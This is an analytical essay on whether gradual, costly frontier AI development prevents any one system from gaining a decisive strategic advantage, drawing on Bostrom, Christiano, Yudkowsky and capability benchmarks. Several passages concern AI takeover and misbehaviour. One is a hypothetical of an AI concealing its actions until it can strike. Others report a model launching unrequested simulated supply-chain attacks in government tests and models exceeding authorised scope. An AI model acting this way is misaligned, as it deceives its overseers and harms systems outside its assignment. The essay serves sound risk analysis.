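# Does slow, smooth AI progress rule out a decisive advantage and let us learn from failures?

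## The argument and the terms it uses

Frontier models are AI systems whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who study AI risk have long disagreed about whether one such system, or whoever controls it, could come to dominate the world, and whether humanity would get the chance to correct its mistakes along the way.

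One reassuring argument is that frontier models are very expensive to train and each improves only somewhat on the last, so no company will get far enough ahead for its model to dominate, and when a model does go wrong, the world will survive and learn from it. People usually draw these two conclusions together, and much confusion comes from treating evidence that no single model will dominate as evidence that we will be able to learn from failures.

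### The picture the argument opposes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term for the kind of lead at issue, a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to make complete world domination possible. In the chapter that uses the term, as summarised in Katja Grace's reading group notes, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom asks whether a single AI project will get to dictate the future. He splits this into whether a project will gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives an example of using the advantage this way, in which the leader stops all other AI programmes by threat or military action.

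Bostrom argues that a decisive advantage comes from a gap in capability between the leading project and the rest. The size of that gap depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A project three months behind the leader is close if capability takes years to double, but hopelessly behind if it doubles every week. Grace reports that leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers, which could be enough for a decisive advantage in a fast takeoff. Even if a second project begins takeoff before the first has finished, it might be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence. Bostrom also lists other factors that widen or narrow the gap, such as how easily ideas spread and whether governments seize the winnings.

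*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, reconstructs the full argument. Machine intelligence is easy to improve, so a system that works on its own design undergoes an "intelligence explosion", a rapidly accelerating rise in intelligence. This gives the system a decisive strategic advantage, and its unpredictable goals then determine what happens to humanity. On this account, the first serious failure is also the last, because nobody else can respond to it.

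Later writers have tightened the definition. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, requires that an actor be able to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own, and that it plausibly have the political will to do so. Bostrom separates ability from willingness, which is more useful here because a project that could take over the world but declines to is very different from one that never could. The level of technology needed for a decisive advantage also changes over time. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. By the same reasoning, a system that could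 overwhelm the world of 2014 might not overwhelm a world full of AI systems nearly as good.

### The argument in six steps

Written out, the reassuring argument goes like this:

1. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of capital.
2. Training improves models gradually.
3. So progress is smooth and rivals stay close to the leader.
4. So no single model gains a decisive strategic advantage.
5. So failures are survivable.
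6. People notice survivable failures and correct them.

This argument is a composite of parts that different people have defended. David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, prominently stated the middle steps in an August 2025 post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces. "Doomer narratives", he wrote, had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were growing more specialised. Fortune (2025) put competition first among his four reasons for optimism. But according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he also called the race "highly dynamic" and acknowledged that the situation could change.

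The leapfrogging is decent evidence that no takeoff of the kind Bostrom describes had begun by August 2025. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if one did begin, because in Bostrom's account projects could be only months apart when the takeoff starts, and the gap could widen during it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an economic case for the same steps in a guest contribution to Grace's notes. He argued that new technologies normally spread. A small group with a technological edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it usually sells or leases its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world, which he found conceivable but unlikely. In the comments he added that even this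 increase would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

One commenter objected that a project need not outproduce the whole economy, since it could overpower a well-chosen part of it or simply steal. Christiano thought it likelier that governments would confiscate the assets of an economically dominant firm. He conceded that if AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them, but he thought this not too likely. The multiple required in his estimate also depends on the budget. A project with a hundred billion dollars needs only a 100-fold increase to reach the same place, so the great expense in step 1 does not obviously support step 4, that no model gains a decisive advantage.

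*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) defends a similar conclusion on the different grounds that there may be no absolute point at which an AI becomes dominant, and that a small lead is usually not enough. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records a narrower claim, that given a slow takeoff it would be surprising if a developer could know in advance that getting some technology first would bring a decisive advantage. The survey replies that this underestimates the power of human-level AI in one party's hands. The claim is also limited to what a developer could know in advance, so even if it is true, a lead that nobody recognised beforehand can still turn out to be decisive.

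The argument is most likely to go wrong in the inferences it marks with "so". Gradual training would make each company's curve smooth, but smooth curves can diverge, and step 3 requires them to stay close together. Step 4 requires the remaining gap to be too small to matter in an actual conflict. Step 5 requires that a failure could be unsurvivable only if one model dominates, a very strong assumption that people rarely state. Step 6 could also fail, because people might survive an accident without finding its cause, or find the cause without anyone paying to fix it.

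The other main participants attack or defend particular steps of the argument. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, though he is thinking more of rival states than rival companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied to the gradualists in 2019 that a soft takeoff can still lead to a decisive advantage. OpenAI and its researcher Boaz Barak have defended a version of the last two steps, in which developers release successively stronger systems and learn from each. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject those steps. Their reason, according to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that a failure to control superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again.

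### Speed, continuity and the number of leaders

Three properties of AI progress get run together under words like "slow" and "gradual".

Speed is how much capability changes in a given time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the organisation's capabilities index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Progress can speed up like this without a sudden jump in capability.

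Progress is continuous if it has no large jumps, however fast it is. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. He says there was an almost critical pile before it, but only one hour earlier. Progress was continuous in the sense that there was a precursor, but an hour is little time to learn from it.

The number of leading actors is a separate question from how fast or smooth progress is. Sacks counted five major American companies competing on frontier models in August 2025. All five could advance very quickly or in fits and starts, and a single company could advance slowly on its own if its rivals ran out of money. Pimpale thinks the properties tend to go together, because in a slow takeoff several projects may be taking off at once without any of them holding a massive lead. That claim about likelihood needs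 evidence, because it does not follow from the meaning of "slow".

### What Christiano meant by a slow takeoff

The gradualist position draws most on Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

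Christiano's reason for expecting the slow version has two parts. First, a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds the incredibly capable one. Second, the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

Yudkowsky mostly accepts the first part and disputes the second. He argues that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights may have far less than 95% of the effect, and that the environment has thresholds too. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing would wait to strike until it could hide all of it. His favourite case is the chimpanzee, which has most of the human brain's design but almost none of the human impact. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or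 technology, whereas AI companies will be pushing directly for usefulness, so usefulness should rise more steadily. That seems a fair reason to put little weight on the chimps, though it does not establish that AI has no thresholds. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

The word "slow" misleads people badly here. AI Impacts compares Christiano's definition with Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. Over five years it might go from about 1% of human output to 4%, 11%, 33%, 100%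 and then 300%. In the last year, total output doubles from two units to four. Over the preceding four years, it grows from just over one unit to two, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to make that a full doubling. The takeoff counts as slow because this four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, even though AI output was only about 1% of human output five years earlier.

One of Christiano's section headings reads "Slower takeoff means faster progress", by which he meant that AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky disliked the phrasing because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the big effects to be further from today. Neither of them was describing a safe process. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, a slow takeoff gives people time to prepare and to test AI systems somewhat below human level,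 but it also brings the usual confused political and economic competition, with nobody in control.

Economic output may be a poor measure of AI progress. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay at around 5% a year, partly because regulation keeps useful AI out of the economy, until everyone abruptly dies. Open Philanthropy uses a measure that depends less on adoption: the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

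### Why the two conclusions are independent

Even if steps 1 to 4 are all correct and no model ever gains a decisive strategic advantage, failures could be beyond repair. Under mutually assured destruction, as Pimpale describes it, each nuclear power can absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. That ability prevents either side from dominating the other, but it would also make a war between them very hard to recover from. Even without a balance of power, a group that released an engineered pathogen could kill most of humanity and have no prospect of ruling the survivors.

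Even if step 4 is false and one system does gain a decisive advantage, disaster does not necessarily follow. Pimpale recalls that in the late 1940s and early 1950s only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and that some senior officers wanted a preventive war. Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. The American lead may not have been decisive (commenters under Grace's notes argue about it, and one points out how much the Soviet Union had already survived in 1941 and 1942), but it was very large and the United States did not use it. A dominant AI system could likewise do what its developers intended, and if those developers were careful, people might go on finding and fixing its smaller errors for years, though they would depend on the system and its owners to let them.

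## What frontier training costs and how close the rivals are

Frontier training is expensive, as the reassuring argument assumes, and its cost has grown enormously since Bostrom and Christiano wrote. That cost keeps the field small, but a small field doesn't guarantee that the companies in it stay close together. The evidence that they do comes mostly from rankings, which need careful reading.

### What a frontier run needs

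Developers train a model by running data through it on many thousands of specialised chips and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its responses, to improve its outputs. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1e25 FLOP (21 followed by 24 zeros) for GPT-4 in 2023, and that xAI used about 5e26 for Grok 4 in July 2025. It labels the GPT-4 estimate "Likely" and the Grok 4 estimate "Speculative", and it lists no figure for 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

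A training run of 5e26 FLOP that lasts 100 days would require about 5.8e19 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 1e15 operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that, the run would need about 145,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $700 million. The duration, efficiency and rent are round assumptions, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

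The final run is also the smaller part of the expense. Epoch AI found that final runs used less than half of the research computing at OpenAI and at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu). OpenAI spent the rest on experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is training material generated by models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 at roughly $4 billion, based on press projections that Epoch AI calls quite uncertain. Companies also have to pay the skilled staff who do this work. Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures that Epoch AI took from press reports near the end of that year.

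In November 2026 the largest data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures are for the power a site can supply to its computers, which a company may split among many jobs, so a gigawatt site does not imply a gigawatt training run. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

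In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds up what five companies plan to invest in 2026 and gets as much as $828 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft roughly $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, may spend $88 billion. These figures are the top of each company's own forecast. Most of this money has already been spent. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts over $515 billion spent by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta by the end of September, including over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. This spending also pays for chips and buildings that serve customers, so it is not the cost of training alone.

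So a small group is very unlikely to train a frontier model from scratch in secret. The largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars to build, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how its staff find them from satellite images and building permits. A secret government-backed project is more plausible. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%, so uncatalogued sites may hold a good deal of computing capacity. Analysts can use a satellite image of a cooling plant to estimate roughly how many chips a building can hold, but they can learn very little from it about the model a company is training inside.

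### How close the rivals are

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI found that 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as a lead that "has changed hands 17 times".

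That phrase makes the race sound closer than it was, because Epoch AI counts models, and a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. Twice in about a year, OpenAI held the lead for roughly half a year while the leading model changed. Its o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and o1 then led for another 98, for a total of 194 days. In 2025, Epoch AI's list of record-holders shows o3 taking the lead on 16 April, followed by o3-pro and then, in August, GPT-5. OpenAI's lead lasted 174 days, until 7 October.

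Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 in October 2025 against 150.0 for GPT-5, though the uncertainty in each score is several points. If Epoch AI counted only statistically significant changes, some models would have led for longer.

By mid-July 2026, the leading models were close together in a different ranking, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 57. Six companies had a model above 50, up from two in early June. Claude Fable 5 had led since 9 June, but its margin had shrunk from four points to one.

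Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means its developer publishes the weights and anyone with enough hardware can run it. Open-weight models are a useful test of how quickly capability spreads, because a company cannot take back weights it has published. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

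Four months is a generous estimate for the followers. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of its statistical resamples. When it requires the follower's score to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public with private benchmarks, finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that outside hosting services sometimes run open models badly, which makes them look worse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning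 about photographs of furniture assembly. Overall, the lag in the first half of 2026 seems to have been between four months and a year. Kimi K3, which came out after the period Epoch AI studied, may have shortened that lag.

The gap between countries is similar. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the American models on general benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents the release as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. That may be so, but Amodei was talking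 about hacking, and a country can be close on general benchmarks while still well behind in the skill that matters most in a conflict.

These public rankings all compare released models. Epoch AI notes that the top companies with closed models sometimes keep their strongest ones unreleased, whether out of caution about safety or to protect their business. According to Globaia, when METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, assessed Anthropic's progress in autumn 2026, it got a higher figure on a version of the index than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. The gap between two companies' best models could therefore be larger or smaller than the rankings show.

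### Why catching up is cheaper than leading

A leading developer spends much of its money finding out what works. If most research spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost, according to Epoch AI, as quoted by longform.social. Competitors can learn some answers from published papers and others from researchers who change jobs, and a released product shows them at least that the result is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own open-weight reasoning model, R1.

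But matching a leader's scores is easier than matching its usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think the open models of summer 2026 are different, since Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. On that account, the followers took until 2026 to catch up on work customers would pay for.

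The computing needed for a given level of capability also falls over time. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores about 7 points higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, with less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4, scores slightly higher than Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. The second comparison probably overstates the fall in compute needed, since the Grok 4 estimate is speculative and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 within a month, with between a seventh and an eighth of Grok 4's estimated compute.

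Followers can also train on a leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. They send a strong model many questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's view, says that this turns an expensive process of discovery into a cheaper learning problem. Sequoia attributes the Chinese position only partly to distillation, because Chinese companies also have excellent researchers, substantial compute and strong models of their own to start from. It expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive without stopping it. Distillation requires access to at least the leader's outputs, so a leader that stops selling its best model removes some of the help that keeps its rivals close. Some catching up would continue through papers and staff.

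Diminishing returns help followers as well. In an older analysis, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would bring it to about 80%, and a trillion only to 90%. Record pass rates were already higher than those estimates, because people had found better ways to use existing models. If results improve this slowly with money, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget need not be far behind. But CSET also warned that a relatively small improvement might unlock a valuable or risky capability, in which case a few points on a benchmark could matter a great deal.

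### What high costs do to the competition

Frontier training is too expensive for small groups, which leaves few competitors and gives the richest of them an advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. A company with less compute runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer improvements itself and depends more on copying.

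Revenue can widen that difference. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at over $65 billion by August 2026, more than fourteen times what it took in during 2025. The company with the best model attracts the most valuable customers and can spend that revenue on compute for its next model. Followers that sell a similar product months later at much lower prices have less to spend. This could increase the leader's advantage even if every idea leaks within weeks, because followers would still have to buy the chips to use those ideas at the same scale.

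So far money has been a poor predictor of who leads. Grok 4 never reached the top of Epoch AI's index, despite its very large estimated training run. GPT-5 reached it with less training compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI did not expect later OpenAI models to follow that pattern. Rivals also rent computers to each other. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceX, a direct competitor. A company that is behind can still raise money. Meta planned to invest up to $145 billion in 2026, although its best model was nine points behind the leader in the July ranking.

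That last safeguard depends on investors' patience. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five big spenders, all but Microsoft, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they invested more than their operations brought in. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly over worries about AI spending. If capital runs short, everyone may slow down together. Or the weaker companies may drop out while a leader that can fund itself carries on, and its lead would then grow even if its research didn't speed up.

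High costs are therefore a good reason to expect few competitors, most of them visible to outsiders, but not to expect those competitors to stay level. The evidence that they will stay close is that followers have caught up cheaply in the past. Catching up this way depends on leaks, access to the leader's models, and someone being willing to keep funding the followers.

### From one training run to a million copies

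A company that has finished training a model can run it on the same chips. The number of copies the company could run at once is easy to estimate, though the inputs here are illustrative.

Take the earlier run of 5e26 FLOP over 100 days, which used about 5.8e19 FLOP per second. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the finished model needs 1e12 FLOP per token and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, much faster than a person types. One copy then uses 5e13 FLOP per second, and

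5.8e19 ÷ 5e13 ≈ 1.2 million copies.

That figure is before any loss of capacity, which could be large. Chips usually do less arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train, because they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Even if only a tenth of the capacity were usable, the company could run about 120,000 copies. The larger the model, the fewer copies it could run. The company would also give up income by keeping all the copies for itself, since demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

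If two companies have equally good models but one has ten times the compute, that company can run ten times as many copies, even though both score the same on a capability index. A follower that trains cheaply by copying the leader may therefore match the leader's score with only a small fraction of its capacity to run models.

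## Whether AI capabilities grow smoothly

Step 2 of the reassuring argument, that training improves models gradually, is true almost by construction. The inference in step 3, that progress is therefore smooth, is weaker. Training gradually improves a model's predictions, but safety depends on which tasks the model can carry out, and that need not improve in step with its predictions.

### Why training is gradual

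Training starts with a network whose weights are random. The training software gives the network a batch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software measures the error in those probabilities, calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce it, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this with new text, typically hundreds of thousands of times, and almost no single update makes a noticeable difference.

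The usual measure of error is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of about 1.39, and raising that probability to 1/2 would lower the loss to about 0.69.

Loss also falls predictably from smaller models to larger ones. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in training compute C when developers choose the model's size well:

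loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reports that it used a law of this kind to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute.

### Why a smooth loss need not mean smooth skills

In 2022 and 2023 researchers argued over whether skills improve as evenly as loss does. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In one example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, while the version with 13 billion weights did clearly better.

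Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a grader accepts it only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the score rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 60%. They found that over 92% of the claimed cases in one large collection of tests came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps mostly became gradual improvements.

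Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted models' skill against their loss instead of their size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even under scores that gave partial credit. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from the results of smaller models. But on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

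The "mirage" reply is a good answer to the question of whether something strange happens inside the network. It is less reassuring about the practical effects, because real tasks, like strict grading, often give no credit for a nearly correct answer, such as a password with one wrong character.

### The broad measures

The best evidence for smoothness comes from measures that combine many tasks. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the scores. The line for record-holding non-reasoning models rises 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models since September 2024 rises 14 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis also found that progress sped up after April 2024.

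Individual steps along the newer line have been small. The record rose twelve times between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5. The largest rise was 6 points, from o1-mini to o1, and none of the others was much over 3. The line also came close to the score of OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Extended to 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began rolling out the model, the line reaches 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch AI's page on the model lists a score of 167, only a month or two ahead of the line.

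Some of this smoothness comes from how Epoch AI builds the index, which averages dozens of benchmarks and so hides a leap on any one of them. The scale is also arbitrary, as Globaia explains, because Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. A straight line on this scale means that models keep passing harder tests at a regular pace, but their usefulness, or the damage they could do, may not rise by equal amounts each year.

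Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks the pattern against three other measures. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the data, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date, and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. The index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks had all sped up. Two straight lines did best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and growth two to three times as fast afterwards. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data whether progress has moved to a new steady pace or is still speeding up.

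The fourth measure, an index built from a coding test called WeirdML, had not sped up. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not trained much for. There is also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that did speed up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training by trial and error works best. Progress in areas such as negotiation or military planning may have been slower or less even.

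METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls on tasks that take people longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later estimated it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

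The doubling time depends on the start date. It was about seven months measured over the whole series from 2019, and 89 days measured from 2024. In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated about four months, using METR's horizons at an 80% success rate. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, so 89 days may be somewhat too short.

A bigger problem is that models have reached the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, and its spring 2026 estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". The test could not reliably distinguish a later model with a 30-hour horizon from one with a 300-hour horizon. So the time horizon is good evidence of fairly steady exponential growth up to early 2026, but almost no evidence about growth since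 then.

### The abrupt results

On individual tests, progress in 2026 looked much less smooth. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

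That last figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes a model its observations and carries out its moves, and it is the one to compare with earlier scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9%, which the same model achieved on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing its memory of the game. Changing the software around the model therefore made a difference of 37 points on a single day, so some abrupt gains can come without further training.

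The broad measures barely registered this leap. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra gained 6 points on GPT-5.6 Sol in its general index and tied with Claude Fable 5.1. ARC-AGI-3 can also look steadier on a different scale. Index builders commonly assume that a model's chance of passing a test item depends on the gap between its ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

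Here a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. On this assumption, ability rises linearly with the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). The ARC-AGI-3 scores of 0.5%, 30.2% and 62.7% have log-odds of about −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. The log-odds rose by roughly 1.1 a month from March to July and 1.0 a month from July to September, which is close to a straight line.

Three data points from two companies' models cannot establish a trend, and the benchmark's scores are not simple pass rates. The calculation does show how models whose ability grows steadily can score near zero on a test for years and then approach the maximum within months. Although forecasters can use the log-odds, a system's effects on people depend on its success rate.

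The AI Security Institute's cyber results include an abrupt change with more obvious consequences. In September 2026, the institute reported on simulated exercises in which a model could attack targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) says that a pre-release GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse.

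OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the rate more than quadrupled between two models released two months apart. But the rate depends on both whether the model can complete the attack and whether it tries. OpenAI reports a change in the opposite direction on its own test of whether a model facing a very hard task exceeds its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. What a model tries to do can evidently change a great deal from one release to the next, which no capability index tracks, and similar-sounding tests can show changes in opposite directions.

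The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, was a more ordinary step. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, it scored 5.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional assignments and 6.2 points above it on another. But the first of those gains came at less than a third of the older model's cost. A customer with a fixed budget could therefore get more than three times as many assignments done, at slightly better quality, so total output rose much more than the score did.

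### Jumps in the history of technology

Large jumps in a technology are uncommon, but they happen often enough to take seriously. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, is the most thorough attempt to count them. The researchers looked for technologies that might have jumped, chose measures for which they could find data, and calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each new record was. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later. It made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so AI Impacts would count a jump of 95 years.

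The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, 39 of them of at least a century's worth. Many of these jumps came from patchy data or trends with no clear shape. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend, among them the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. The researchers picked trends they suspected of containing jumps, so this share is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

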